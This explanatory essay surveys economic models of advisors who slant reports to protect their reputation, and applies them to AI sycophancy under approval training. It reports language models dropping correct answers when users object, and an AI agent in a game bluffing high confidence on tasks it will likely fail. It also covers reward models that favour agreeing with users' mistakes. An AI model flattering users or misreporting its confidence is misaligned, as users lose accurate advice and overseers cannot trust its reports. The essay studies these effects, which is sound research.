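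The roofer wants a bigger job whatever the homeowner believes, whereas a newspaper that wants to seem accurate would lean in opposite directions for readers who trust the mayor and readers who don't. We could tell these motives apart by giving an advisor the same evidence for audiences with opposite priors and checking whether the advice changes.

Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) concerns an honest advisor whose audience may mistake her for a biased one. Suppose half of all roofers are honest, the other half recommend a new roof to everyone, and half of all roofs really need replacing. A roofer who recommends a repair must be honest. If she recommends a new roof, the chance that she is honest falls to one in three (0.25 / 0.75). An honest roofer who finds a rotten roof therefore loses trust by saying so. If she expects to advise the same homeowner on more important matters later, she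 may recommend a repair that won't hold, so that the homeowner will believe her next time.

The advisor has the same aims as the homeowner and lies only to protect the value of her future advice. Morris's example is a social scientist who has evidence against affirmative action and fears that the policymaker she advises will think her racist. If she worries enough about this, her advice conveys no information. She shifts her advice away from whatever a biased advisor would say, whether or not the audience believes it. The distortion would disappear if the audience were certain of her motives.

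Advisors may also have to worry about seeming biased and seeming ignorant at the same time. In the model in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026), citizens distrust consistent advice as a sign of bias and revised advice as a sign of limited knowledge. A health official could therefore look biased for repeating the same advice all year or uninformed for changing it.

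### Pay that depends on matching someone else's view

Prendergast's "yes men" distort their reports because a manager who cannot measure the truth checks those reports against her own information. They have no political bias or taste for flattery.

Suppose a museum manager wants to know how many visitors an exhibition will draw. She has a rough estimate of her own and pays a worker according to how close his figure comes to it. The worker's research points to 140,000, but he gathers from a remark at lunch that she has about 100,000 in mind. His research also helps him guess her estimate, because both are estimates of the same future attendance. If the remark and the research are equally good guides to her estimate, he reports 120,000, his best guess at the number he is paid to match.

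The manager can try to work backward. If she knows he gave the two numbers equal weight, she can double his report and subtract her own 100,000 to get 140,000. But this recovers his research exactly only if he read her remark correctly. Suppose his research and hers each have an error variance of 1, and his reading of her estimate has an error variance of 2, so that his research and his reading are equally good clues to her estimate. The figure she recovers then has an error variance of 3 instead of 1, so she loses two thirds of the precision of his research.

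If the manager keeps her estimate to herself, the worker's best guess at it is his own finding of 140,000, so he reports that. In a reply to Prendergast mentioned in *Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006), Ewerhart and Schmitz argue that the manager could restore efficiency by also asking the worker to report his private information.

Brandenburger and Polak (1996) study managers who want a high share price. In their model, investors see the manager's decision but never learn whether it was right, so they price the company on how good the decision looks. With the mayor's numbers, investors are 70% sure that plant A would be more profitable than plant B, and the manager's evidence is right 80% of the time. If investors think the manager follows her evidence, they will be 90% sure that she was right if she builds A, but only 63% sure if she builds B. A manager who cares about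 today's price will therefore build A, even if her evidence favours B.

The newspaper's slant stopped at 21% because readers grew suspicious of stories that agreed with them. Suspicion doesn't limit the managers in this way, because investors are judging the decision itself, while readers were judging the newspaper's quality, which an expected story does not prove. Even if investors know that every manager builds A, they still give A a 70% chance of being right, more than the 63% they would give B. The managers' evidence therefore has no effect on what they build, and the company makes the right choice 70% of the time instead of 80%. With these numbers, the managers' choices reflect some of their evidence only if investors are less than two-thirds sure of A.

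### Why learning the truth does not bring full honesty

Neither the museum manager nor the investors learn the right answer before passing judgment. Ottaviani and Sørensen study experts whose audience can compare their reports with what happened, which might be expected to make the experts honest.

In the simplest version there are two states, two signals and an expert who doesn't know her own ability. Let q be the prior probability of rain, and let Et be the audience's estimate of a forecaster's ability on a scale where 0 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is never wrong. Her signal is then right with probability (1 + Et)/2. She reports it honestly if

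(1 − Et)/2 ≤ q ≤ (1 + Et)/2

A forecaster who wants to seem well informed, and whose signal is right 80% of the time, will report it honestly as long as the prior probability of rain is between 20% and 80%. If the prior is 90% and her instruments indicate a dry day, the chance of a dry day is still only 31% (0.08 / 0.26). She is more likely to be right if she says rain, so she says rain whatever her instruments show, and her listeners learn nothing from her. This matters to someone who would cancel a picnic at a 90% chance of rain but hold it at 69%.

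Apart from such one-sided questions, verification makes the forecaster fully honest, but Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this result depends on there being only two possible signals. With two signals, she can lie only by giving the opposite answer, and honesty can be better by a clear margin. When evidence varies continuously in strength, she can shade her report slightly, so full honesty requires that her true signal always be exactly the best one to claim. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that this condition fails for almost all priors and almost all ways of valuing reputation.

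Suppose the usual temperature is 10 degrees, the forecaster's instruments point to 20, and she trusts both equally, so she expects 15. If her listeners think she is reporting her raw reading and judge her by how close it comes to the actual temperature, she does best to claim a reading of 15. If they realise this and treat a report of 15 as a reading of 20, she does best to report 12.5, so that they infer a reading of 15. Whatever rule her reports follow, if it lets listeners work out each reading exactly, she has a reason to break it.

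#### How the strength of the evidence gets lost

In their companion article, Ottaviani and Sørensen work out what can get through in a tractable case. The signal s and the state x both lie between −1 and 1, ability t lies between 0 and 1, and the signal has density

f(s | x, t) = (1 + stx) / 2

Positive signals point toward positive states, and signals further from zero are stronger evidence. The higher the ability, the more closely the signal follows the state. Since listeners care only about what a message reveals, they can label each message m by the average signal of the forecasters who send it. A message then earns a reputational payoff of

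W(m | x) = mx / (1 + mx·Et)

To see what the forecaster will do, let x be either 1 for rain or −1 for a dry day, with equal prior probability. Given her signal, she puts a probability of (1 + s·Et)/2 on rain. Averaging W over the two outcomes gives her expected payoff:

V(m | s) = Et · m(s − m) / (1 − m²Et²)

If she honestly sends m = s, this is zero, the same as for a neutral message. It is positive only if m lies between 0 and s. With Et at 0.5, a forecaster whose signal is 0.8 does best by reporting it as about 0.42, closer to the middle, even though everyone will see tomorrow's weather.

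The same formula shows why an equilibrium can have at most two messages. Suppose forecasters used two messages that both favoured rain, a weak one and a strong one. Some forecaster with a signal between them would have to be indifferent between the two. But for her, s − m is positive for the weak message and negative for the strong one, so she always does better with the weak message. Each side can therefore have only one message, "rain" or "dry". Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no informative equilibrium in this model has more than two messages, whatever the prior.

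A forecaster with a signal of 0.8 thinks that rain is 70% likely, and one with a signal of 0.1 thinks it is 52.5% likely. Both say "rain", and listeners put the probability at 62.5%, so they learn which way the evidence points but not how strong it is. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model cannot show this loss because its newspaper has only two stories to print.

Even the two-message equilibrium exists only if the prior is close enough to 50%. When Et is 0.5, the prior must be between about 49.3% and 50.7%. A better reputation widens this range, but no forecaster is credible if the prior is below one third or above two thirds. These limits are specific to this model. If signals follow a bell curve, a two-message equilibrium always exists, and Ottaviani and Sørensen construct another example with three messages. The loss of intensity holds more generally than the exact number of messages. It persists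 even if the expert also cares somewhat about the listener's decision, as long as reputation matters enough to her.

The loss can also accumulate when several experts report in turn, each after hearing the earlier reports. After enough of them have said "rain", the next one will say it too, whatever her instruments show. Later reports then add no information, even though everyone is still uncertain. People will eventually find out whether it rained, but too late to recover the evidence that the later experts left out.

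Verification helps, then, but it doesn't generally restore full honesty. Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999), in *Professional Advice*, an earlier version of the companion article, find that the expert cannot communicate any information if the evaluator learns nothing about the state from outside. With outside information, an expert's forecast of rain can be informative, but listeners still can't learn how strongly she believes it. Full honesty is possible if a signal is either exactly right or worthless, as with a witness who either read the number plate or didn't. It is also possible if the audience has no prior leaning.

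Outsiders cannot easily test for this loss, because a forecaster's statements can be right on average and still leave out much of what she knew. They would need to see her private evidence and check whether it predicts the outcome better than her report alone. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that such evidence is rarely available.

### Advisors who contradict their audience

Concern for reputation can also push advice away from what the audience believes. In a 2004 article, Levy found that decision-makers who care about their reputation may contradict the prior belief too often. This can happen when they know their own ability.

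Suppose again that rain has a prior of 70%, that good forecasters are right 90% of the time and mediocre ones 60%, and that each forecaster now knows which she is. Each is supposed to say which outcome she thinks more likely. A good forecaster whose instruments point to a dry day is 79% sure of it and says so. A mediocre one with the same evidence thinks a dry day only 39% likely, so she should predict rain. If everyone is honest, only good forecasters ever predict a dry day. Anyone who predicts one proves that she is good, even if it then rains, so mediocre forecasters will be tempted to predict dry days too. As more of them do so, the prediction becomes weaker evidence of skill.

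This seems to contradict the case of the forecaster who shades toward the usual temperature. Ottaviani and Sørensen explain that the direction of the distortion depends partly on what listeners take the report to be. In their examples, an expert who knows her ability shades toward the expected answer if listeners expect her raw signal, and exaggerates if they expect her considered estimate. A good forecaster trusts her instruments more, so her considered estimates are further from the expected answer, and a mediocre one can imitate that by exaggerating. To predict which way an advisor will lean, we need to know whether her audience thinks it is hearing her evidence or her conclusion.

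Hörner and Onuchic show that the judge's own behaviour can remove the speakers' incentive to give the expected answer. In their model, a judge hears two speakers, an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing, and each wants to be chosen. Their leading application is a person comparing answers from two chatbots. For a simple numerical example, suppose the speakers are two tour guides, and a visitor asks them when a church was built. Any date between 1000 and 1200 is equally likely, and her own estimate from the stonework is accurate to within 25 years.

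If only one guide's date fits what she saw, she knows that he is the expert. If both fit, she can't tell them apart. If she then tosses a coin, the quack will name only dates between 1050 and 1150, because he wants a date that is likely to fit, and 1200 fits only half as often as 1100 (12.5% against 25%). If she instead favours the more extreme date, by an amount that exactly makes up for its lower chance of fitting, every date is equally good for the quack, and he spreads his guesses evenly over the two centuries. The expert does best by telling the truth. She then picks the expert about 89% of the time, and no other procedure does better, including a longer debate between the guides.

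This works because a guide is rewarded by being chosen, and the visitor can choose either guide when she thinks both equally credible. If she had to reward each guide according to how likely she thought he was to be the expert, two equally credible guides would get the same reward, and the quack would go back to giving safe dates.

This is a lot to expect of a visitor, though. Her preference for extreme dates has to follow a particular curve, and because it applies only when she is indifferent, she has no incentive to adopt it. The result shows that honest advice is possible in this setting, but not that ordinary judges will bring it about.

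Even with a judge who behaves this way, the quack panders if true answers cluster near the middle or if the judge already trusts him more than his rival. If the visitor begins 60% sure that the first guide is the expert, a bluffing first guide names only dates from about 1033 to 1167, while a bluffing second guide still uses the whole range. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2026) uses a separate model, in which experts choose whether to recommend a risky option. Under a mild condition, experts with better reputations demand at least as strong a signal as others do before recommending it. Both results suggest that trusted advisors may be more cautious.

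### The cost of saying "I don't know"

The quack in Hörner and Onuchic's model has to name a date. A real quack could admit that he has no idea, but advisors often avoid doing so. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) quotes a story about Daryl Morey, who told McKinsey interviewers that he sounded uncertain because he was. He learned that clients paying so much expected certainty.

In Backus and Little's model, some questions cannot be answered from the available evidence. Suppose a client asks a consultant whether raising a price will increase revenue, and everyone starts out 70% sure that it will. Half of all consultants are competent, and 40% of such questions are answerable. A competent consultant learns the answer if the question is answerable, and otherwise learns only that it is unanswerable. An incompetent consultant learns nothing.

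First suppose that the client later learns what happened to revenue, and expects consultants to admit when they don't know. If a consultant admits this, she puts the chance that he is competent at 0.375 (0.3 / 0.8), because competent people sometimes face unanswerable questions. If he says yes instead, he has a 70% chance of being right, in which case she is certain he is competent. If he is wrong, Backus and Little argue that the worst she can reasonably conclude is that he didn't know, which leaves his reputation at 0.375. Guessing gives him an expected reputation of about 0.81, so he guesses. They find that checking answers against the truth never gets an expert who cares only about his reputation to admit uncertainty.

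Suppose the client also learns whether the question was answerable. A competent consultant who knows that it was not will say so, because any definite answer would make him look incompetent. An incompetent one doesn't know whether it was. If he admits ignorance, his reputation stays at 0.5 when the question was unanswerable and falls to 0 when a competent consultant would have known the answer, so it averages 0.30. If he says yes, he seems competent only if the question was answerable and he guessed right, which has a probability of 0.28. So he admits ignorance too. If more than about 42% of questions were answerable, incompetent consultants would begin to guess, but competent ones could still be honest.

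Backus and Little suggest that peer review can supply this kind of check, since other experts can judge whether a question has an answer without answering it themselves. Their negative result depends on the assumption that the client can't treat a wrong guess as proof of incompetence, because a competent consultant without an answer has the same reason to guess. If the client could treat it that way, fear of being wrong might sometimes be enough to keep consultants honest.

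An expert can also hide the limits of his competence by leaving out detail. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) models an expert who could say what the right action depends on, such as which patients a drug helps. If seeming incompetent would hurt them enough, even competent experts pretend not to know this and recommend one action for everyone. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) models an analyst who chooses when to make a prediction. Any prediction hurts his reputation in the short run, and later ones hurt it more, while staying silent gradually improves it. Backus and Little's consultant can't wait, because he has to respond to a question.

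### Telling the distortions apart

The same report can come from several of these motives, so the best evidence is usually how reports change when the advisor's situation changes.

| Model | What the advisor wants | Which way the report bends | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentzkow and Shapiro | To seem accurate | Toward the audience's prior | Slant falls when the audience is more likely to learn the truth |
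| Mullainathan and Shleifer | To sell news that readers enjoy | Toward readers' beliefs | Readers choose the agreeable source even after learning that both are equally accurate |
| Crawford and Sobel | A different decision from the one that suits the listener | Toward the advisor's own preferred outcome, in vague terms | The lean is the same for audiences with opposite priors |
| Morris | To seem unbiased | Away from what a biased advisor would say | The distortion ends when the audience is sure of the advisor's motives |
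| Prendergast | To match the manager's estimate | Toward what the worker thinks the manager believes | The distortion ends when the manager hides her estimate |
| Brandenburger and Polak | A high share price today | Toward the decision investors expect to be right | Choices change when pay depends on later profits |
| Ottaviani and Sørensen | To seem well informed when the truth will come out | Usually toward the expected answer, with the strength of the evidence lost | The advisor's private evidence predicts outcomes better than the report does |
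| Levy | To seem able, knowing her own ability | Away from the prior | Contrarian reports turn out wrong more often than honest ones would |
| Hörner and Onuchic | To be chosen over a rival | Toward safe answers if an uninformed speaker is already the favourite | A favoured speaker's errors cluster around answers the judge finds plausible |
| Backus and Little | To hide ignorance | Toward a definite answer | The advisor gives confident answers to questions that nobody could have answered |

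## Whether the argument applies to an AI trained on human approval

Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper slants its stories to protect future sales, and Ottaviani and Sørensen's forecaster shades her predictions to protect her career. The AI that the woman asks about her flatmate has no sales or career to protect. If the economists' argument applies to it, approval training must do the work that these ambitions do for people. The argument then rests on five premises:

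1. Training gives the model more reward when raters think its answer is better.
2. Raters tend to think an answer is better when it agrees with them.
3. The model can detect what its audience believes.
4. The model has evidence of its own, which sometimes points the other way.
5. Adjusting the model to earn more reward produces slant, even if nobody intends it.

### What raters reward

Approval training almost by definition rewards answers that raters think are good, since developers fit the reward model to raters' choices. But while a newspaper reader sees one story and asks what it reveals about the newspaper, a rater usually sees two answers from the same model and says which is better. Suppose one answer blames the flatmate for the unpaid bill and the other blames the woman. Opposite verdicts from the same source give the rater no evidence about who was at fault, so if the answers are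 otherwise equally good, the rater can only go by prior belief. A rater who is 70% sure that the flatmate was at fault should think the answer blaming the flatmate is more likely to be right.

This makes her more like the investors in Brandenburger and Polak's model, who judged the decision itself, than like newspaper readers. Knowing that the AI leans toward her view would not change her choice, because that leaning is not evidence of who should have paid the bill.

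If 70% of raters choose the answer that blames the flatmate, fitting the reward model gives that answer a score log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher than the alternative. There is some evidence that raters do favour agreement. Cheng and colleagues' participants gave higher ratings to answers that took their side. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

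Raters may prefer agreement partly because they enjoy hearing that they are right. A reward model predicts their choices whatever the reasons behind them, so it doesn't need to separate this pleasure from honest judgment. We therefore need the economists' models only to explain why agreement would still earn reward if raters set their feelings aside.

### Raters and users as separate audiences

An AI moral judge's audiences include the raters whose choices the developer collects before release and the person asking the question. These two audiences may have different priors, so leaning toward one may mean leaning away from the other.

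If a model leans toward what the pooled raters believe, everyone gets the same slant. Suppose most raters think that whoever signed the lease should pay the bills. The woman and her flatmate would then get the same verdict, and comparing their chats would not reveal the slant. If the model instead leans toward whoever is asking, it may tell each of them that the other was at fault. Anyone who saw both chats could see the contradiction, but the two of them may never compare their chats.

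Pooled raters can also teach a model to side with whoever is asking. Shapira and colleagues point out that a rater may choose the more supportive or face-saving answer without sharing the user's belief. The comparisons can then reward agreement with whatever stance the prompt takes, even if they cover both sides of an issue equally. Raters may also choose answers that match their own beliefs, and that bias should be strongest when the rater wrote the prompt.

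In either case, the model can easily find out what its audience thinks. Prendergast's museum worker had to guess his manager's estimate from a remark at lunch, whereas the woman tells the whole story from her own point of view. Shapira and colleagues distinguish a stated belief, as when a user says that climate change is a hoax, from an implied one, as when a user asks why so-called experts lie about it. The model can lean toward the pooled raters without reading the user, because the reward scores already reflect what the raters think.

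### Whether the model has evidence to suppress

Slant also requires the model's own evidence to contradict what the audience believes. On factual questions, we can look for this by asking the model before the user gives an opinion. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used the SycEval benchmark to ask three open models mathematical and medical questions and then dispute their correct answers. The released versions switched to a wrong answer at rates between 43% and 68%. A model that drops a correct answer under pressure looks very much like an advisor suppressing its signal. A user's objection can also be evidence, though it is weak evidence about arithmetic.

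On a moral question, the model's evidence is whatever in the story bears on who was at fault, and there is no agreed correct answer to check its verdict against. We could still ask the model about the unpaid bill many times in neutral terms and count the verdicts. If nine answers in ten blame the woman, the model's reading of the story goes against her. That is enough for the argument, even if the model has no considered moral opinion.

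A model's moral verdicts also come from human writing and human labels, so it may repeat its raters' mistakes. If it blamed the flatmate every time it was given the neutral story, a verdict for the woman would not be slanted, even if it were wrong. A model that leans toward common opinion may therefore be imitating that opinion without having any evidence against it.

### What the right answer is in ethics

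In Gentzkow and Shapiro's example, the mayor either sold the contract or didn't. What plays the role of that fact in a moral question depends on what makes a moral verdict correct, and philosophers disagree about that.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, the woman's prior can be false, just as a reader's belief about the mayor can be, and the economists' argument applies with little change. She will probably never learn the right answer, so the AI is like a newspaper whose stories nobody checks.

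On an ideal-reflection view, the correct verdict is the one people would reach if they knew all the facts, heard from everyone involved and thought about it calmly. The true state is therefore a fact about people, and their present opinions are estimates of it. An AI would be slanting if it told the woman what she thinks now when its evidence suggests that she would change her mind after hearing her flatmate's side. This view allows some verification, because someone could let her hear that side and then ask her again. It is harder to say what the AI should report if she and her flatmate would still disagree after that reflection.

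Suppose instead that raters' actual attitudes settle the moral question. A model that matches their attitudes is then reporting the truth rather than slanting. The economists' result doesn't apply, because the audience cannot be mistaken about what it is judging. People could still disagree about facts, such as whether the flatmate had promised to pay. It would also matter whose attitudes count. If the raters' pooled attitudes do, a model that sides with each user in turn is still slanting. If each person's own attitudes settle the question for her, the woman and the flatmate could receive opposite verdicts that are both correct.

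### How optimisation produces slant

A newspaper editor could work out that clearing the mayor is good for business. Nobody needs to reason like this in approval training. Shapira and colleagues show this by treating training as a trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer y by a weight that grows with its reward r(y):

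new P(y) = P(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

β (beta) measures how strongly the developer optimizes for reward, and Z is the average weight, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1.

Suppose that before this training, the model sides with the woman in 10% of its answers to her story, and that answers siding with her have the 0.85-point lead calculated above. After training, that share rises to 21% if β is 1, 38% if β is 2, 77% if β is 4 and 99% if β is 8.

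The slant in the example of the mayor also stopped at 21%, by coincidence. It stopped there because readers who expected slant gave less credit for agreement. A fixed reward model makes no such adjustment, so an answer that sides with the woman keeps its 0.85-point lead however often the model gives it. Only the limit on β restrains the slant, and developers set that limit for other reasons. They can collect new comparisons and refit the reward model, but raters who compare opposite verdicts side by side will still have only their prior to judge by.

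#### The covariance condition

The general result in Shapira and colleagues' paper covers any feature of an answer. Let g be 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. Then

average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Agreement increases exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that, among the starting model's answers, those that agree tend to have larger weights. When β is small, the condition is that agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones.

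The covariance also depends on how varied the starting model's answers are. If the model agrees with the user in a share p of its answers, the change in that share is proportional to p(1 − p). With a 0.85-point lead and β at 1, the share would rise by 20 percentage points for a model that agreed half the time, and by little more than one point for a model that agreed 1% of the time. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time, whatever the user thinks, would therefore change fairly little under this pressure, at least if β is moderate.

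When a developer optimises hard for reward, a few unusually high-scoring answers can greatly change how often the model agrees. Suppose correcting answers all score 0.5, while agreeing answers score 0 except for one in twenty, which scores 5. Agreeing answers average only 0.25, so slight optimisation makes the model agree a little less. With β at 1, however, agreement rises from 10% to 36%, because each high-scoring answer gets about 90 times the weight of a correcting answer. A developer who tested only a small amount of training could therefore wrongly expect more training to reduce agreement.

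Selection alone produces the same slant, without any change to the model. In best-of-N selection, the developer draws N answers from the model and shows the user the one with the highest reward. If 10% of the model's answers side with the woman and these always score higher, she gets an answer on her side 57% of the time when N is 8 and 97% of the time when N is 32.

#### From raters' choices to the reward

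Optimisation can amplify a bias towards agreement in the reward but cannot create one, so Shapira and colleagues trace the bias back to the raters. They consider only pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects her, because only these directly compare the two kinds of answer. For each pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, then average these values to get their bias statistic, B. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every pair, B is 0.41. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones if and only if B is above zero.

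The reward can favor correction even when raters usually choose agreement, because a few answers they strongly dislike can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose nine agreeing answers in ten beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers still win 54% of comparisons, but B is about −0.1, so the reward tilts slightly toward correction.

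Real reward models don't fit raters' choices perfectly. Shapira and colleagues prove that even then the reward favours agreement if B exceeds ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the average error in the predicted choice probabilities on mixed pairs and every probability lies between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 3 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, B must exceed 0.33. A steady 60% preference for agreement would be enough.

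#### Tests on factual questions

To measure how often rewards favor agreeing with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues added a mistaken belief to factual questions. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsements earned the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the rate was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

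They then used best-of-N selection on answers from another model. On prompts where the reward favored agreement, choosing from more candidates made the selected answer agree with the mistake more often. On the other prompts, it made agreement less common. The second model also endorsed more mistakes after RLHF than before it.

The prediction about direction thus held for a model other than the one that supplied the measurements. But the reward favoured the truth on most prompts, and all of these questions had answers that someone could look up. Raters have less to check on moral questions, which could make rewards tilt toward agreement more often. But raters might also punish an answer that excuses obvious cruelty more severely than one that gets a date wrong, which could make the tilt less common. Shapira and colleagues did not test moral questions, so how often rewards tilt toward agreement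 on them is unknown.

### Evidence that the slant comes earlier

A chatbot's developer first trains the model to predict large amounts of text (pre-training), then trains it on example prompts paired with suitable answers (instruction tuning). Training on human approval, called preference training, comes last and uses RLHF or a related method. If approval created most sycophancy, sycophancy should appear mainly at this last stage.

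Yang and colleagues used three benchmarks to test this on three families of small models whose developers had released the intermediate versions. SycEval counts the correct answers that a model drops when the user objects. A set of questions by Perez and colleagues measures how often a model endorses an opinion that fits the user's self-description, where 50% would be neutral. ELEPHANT scores how much a model's advice flatters the user, for example by validating the user's feelings or accepting a doubtful framing. The table gives the share of sycophantic answers at each stage.

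| Benchmark | Model | After pre-training | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
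| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After instruction tuning, every model already scored at least 92% of what it scored after preference training. The largest later increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from a final stage that rewards answers a program can check, so it is hard to attribute to raters' preference for agreement.

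Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They identified a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguishes agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Instruction data and preference data scored about the same per example in two of the three model families. But training used 7 to 43 times as many instruction examples as preference examples, and in every family the four highest-scoring datasets were instruction datasets. These datasets often featured named characters and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the measure may partly reflect warmth.

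This is strong evidence that these models did not become sycophantic during preference training. It is weaker evidence about other models, because these three are small (3 to 8 billion parameters) and two of the families used direct preference optimisation, which has the same target as RLHF but doesn't use a separate reward model. The ELEPHANT score in the table includes how warmly models treat Reddit users whom the forum had judged in the wrong, but not the models' own verdicts on those users.

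Yang and colleagues point to another limit. Much of the instruction data came from leading commercial models that had already had preference training, so approval may have shaped the answers before the open models learned from them. They also scored a dataset of preferences among human-written answers, which activated the sycophancy direction less than either kind of training data did. This fits the idea that tuned models passed on an agreeable style, though one dataset can't settle the question.

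Part of the incentive account still holds. In all three families, the answers that raters preferred scored higher on the sycophancy direction than the ones they rejected. Shapira and colleagues' theorem also predicts little change when a model already agrees with users most of the time. If a model agrees with a user 92% of the time, that rate would rise only to about 96%, even with the 0.85-point lead and β at 1. On SycEval, the models had plenty of room to become more sycophantic, but preference training made two of the three less so. That is also consistent with the theorem if the reward there favoured correct answers.

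So the incentive account explains why sycophancy persists better than it explains where it starts. A newspaper might begin clearing mayors out of habit, and readers' approval would give it no reason to stop. But if most of the slant comes from imitation, changing how raters score answers would leave much of it in place unless developers also changed the examples the AI learns from.

### When a model cannot separate agreement from honesty

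A model's starting habits could also affect what it learns from approval. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) models a learner that either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects her, then finds out whether she approved. The learner wrongly assumes that if agreeing wins approval with probability θ, correcting her wins it with probability 1 − θ. So each time agreeing wins approval, the learner counts this as evidence that correcting her would not have.

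Let pS be the true chance that agreeing wins approval, pH the true chance that honesty does, and s the share of the time that the learner agrees. The belief that fits its experience best is

θ = s × pS + (1 − s) × (1 − pH)

The flawed learner agrees whenever θ is above one half. Suppose honesty wins approval 80% of the time and agreement 70%. A learner that understood these odds would always be honest. The flawed learner becomes fully honest only if it starts out agreeing less than 60% of the time. If it starts above 60%, it concludes that agreement is the better choice, agrees every time and never finds out that honesty would win approval more often. If both probabilities are below one half, it switches back and forth between honesty and agreement.

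Honesty is therefore the only stable outcome when honest answers win approval more than half the time and sycophantic ones less than half. It isn't enough for honest answers to do better on average. Together with Yang and colleagues' results, this suggests how a habit of agreeing with users, learned in instruction tuning, could survive raters who mildly prefer honesty. The three models already agreed with users' opinions 80% to 92% of the time before preference training began.

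Xu and colleagues tested the prediction on six families of language models. They described the choice in a prompt, told each model after every round whether its answer had won the reward, and varied the two probabilities. The models settled reliably on honesty only in the region the theory predicts. When both answers usually won, different runs settled on different answers, and when both usually lost, the models kept switching.

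A player following a much simpler rule, repeating whatever just won and switching after a loss, would also get stuck when both options usually win and alternate when both usually lose. So the experiment gives little reason to think that the models hold the mistaken belief that the theory describes. It also involved no retraining, and RLHF normally compares answers with each other instead of passing or failing each one.

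### Models that know what pays

If training can make models slant their advice unintentionally, it matters less whether they would do it on purpose. It still matters somewhat, because a model that could work out what its audience rewards might slant its advice in situations its training never covered. Two groups have put language models in advice games to see what they do when told which advice is rewarded.

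*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) used Crawford and Sobel's model. Like the roofer, the AI learned a true value between 0 and 1 and wanted the listener to act on a slightly higher one. In theory, a difference of 0.12 allows at most two credible messages, in effect "low" and "high".

Most of the time, the eight models instead announced the true value plus the difference. On a scale from 0, where messages reveal nothing, to 1, where they reveal everything, the models averaged 0.82, while the theoretical maximum at this difference is 0.18. The average excludes one model that broke the message format too often. Models told to maximise their own payoff behaved almost the same as models told to be honest.

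A listener who knows about the 0.12 exaggeration can subtract it, so exaggerating gained the models nothing. The roofer would anticipate this and exaggerate more, but the models did not. When the researchers told them how many intervals the theoretical solution has, the more advanced reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages. They could evidently play the game strategically but rarely did so unprompted. The planned analysis had misread many of these messages, so the researchers instead checked the interval each message stated.

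In *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), the advisor has a reputation to protect. For example, a software engineer can write a feature herself or pay a fee for an AI agent to try. The agent knows whether it is likely to succeed and reports high or low confidence. It earns the fee whenever she hires it, but if it fails, she may trust it less next time. She learns how well it does only if she hires it.

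Honest reporting is not an equilibrium here either. If the human expected honesty, she would put any failure down to bad luck, so the agent would lose nothing by claiming high confidence on a task it will probably fail. The agent's best strategy usually involves some bluffing, and in many situations it should bluff every time.

Arghal and colleagues gave a language model the agent's role and told it the true chance of success for each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete. Where the best strategy was always to bluff, it bluffed 72% of the time, apparently because it underestimated how readily the engineer would hire it and overestimated how much a failure would damage its reputation.

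Arghal and colleagues repeated the experiment with real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances of being right. It was already overconfident outside the game, with an average confidence of 82% and an accuracy of 73%. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, and its confidence became a much weaker guide to which answers were right. They calculated that a trusting user who received reports like those in the first experiment would lose 68% of what she could gain from the agent. About 71% of that loss comes from information missing from the reports, so even a user who knew exactly how the agent behaved could not recover that part.

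The two results may reflect the same tendency to shift reports toward whatever is rewarded. A listener can correct for this shift when the reports are numbers, but not when there are only two possible reports. A verdict on who was to blame for the unpaid bill is closer to a two-way choice.

Neither game puts the model in the position of an AI moral judge. A prompt sets the payoffs, whereas approval training changes the model itself. In the games, the advisor earns more when the listener chooses a higher number or hires it, and it gains nothing by matching what the listener already thinks. The games show that telling a model which outcomes earn it more can change its reports, at least in some settings. They do not test whether the model shifts its reports toward what its audience already believes.

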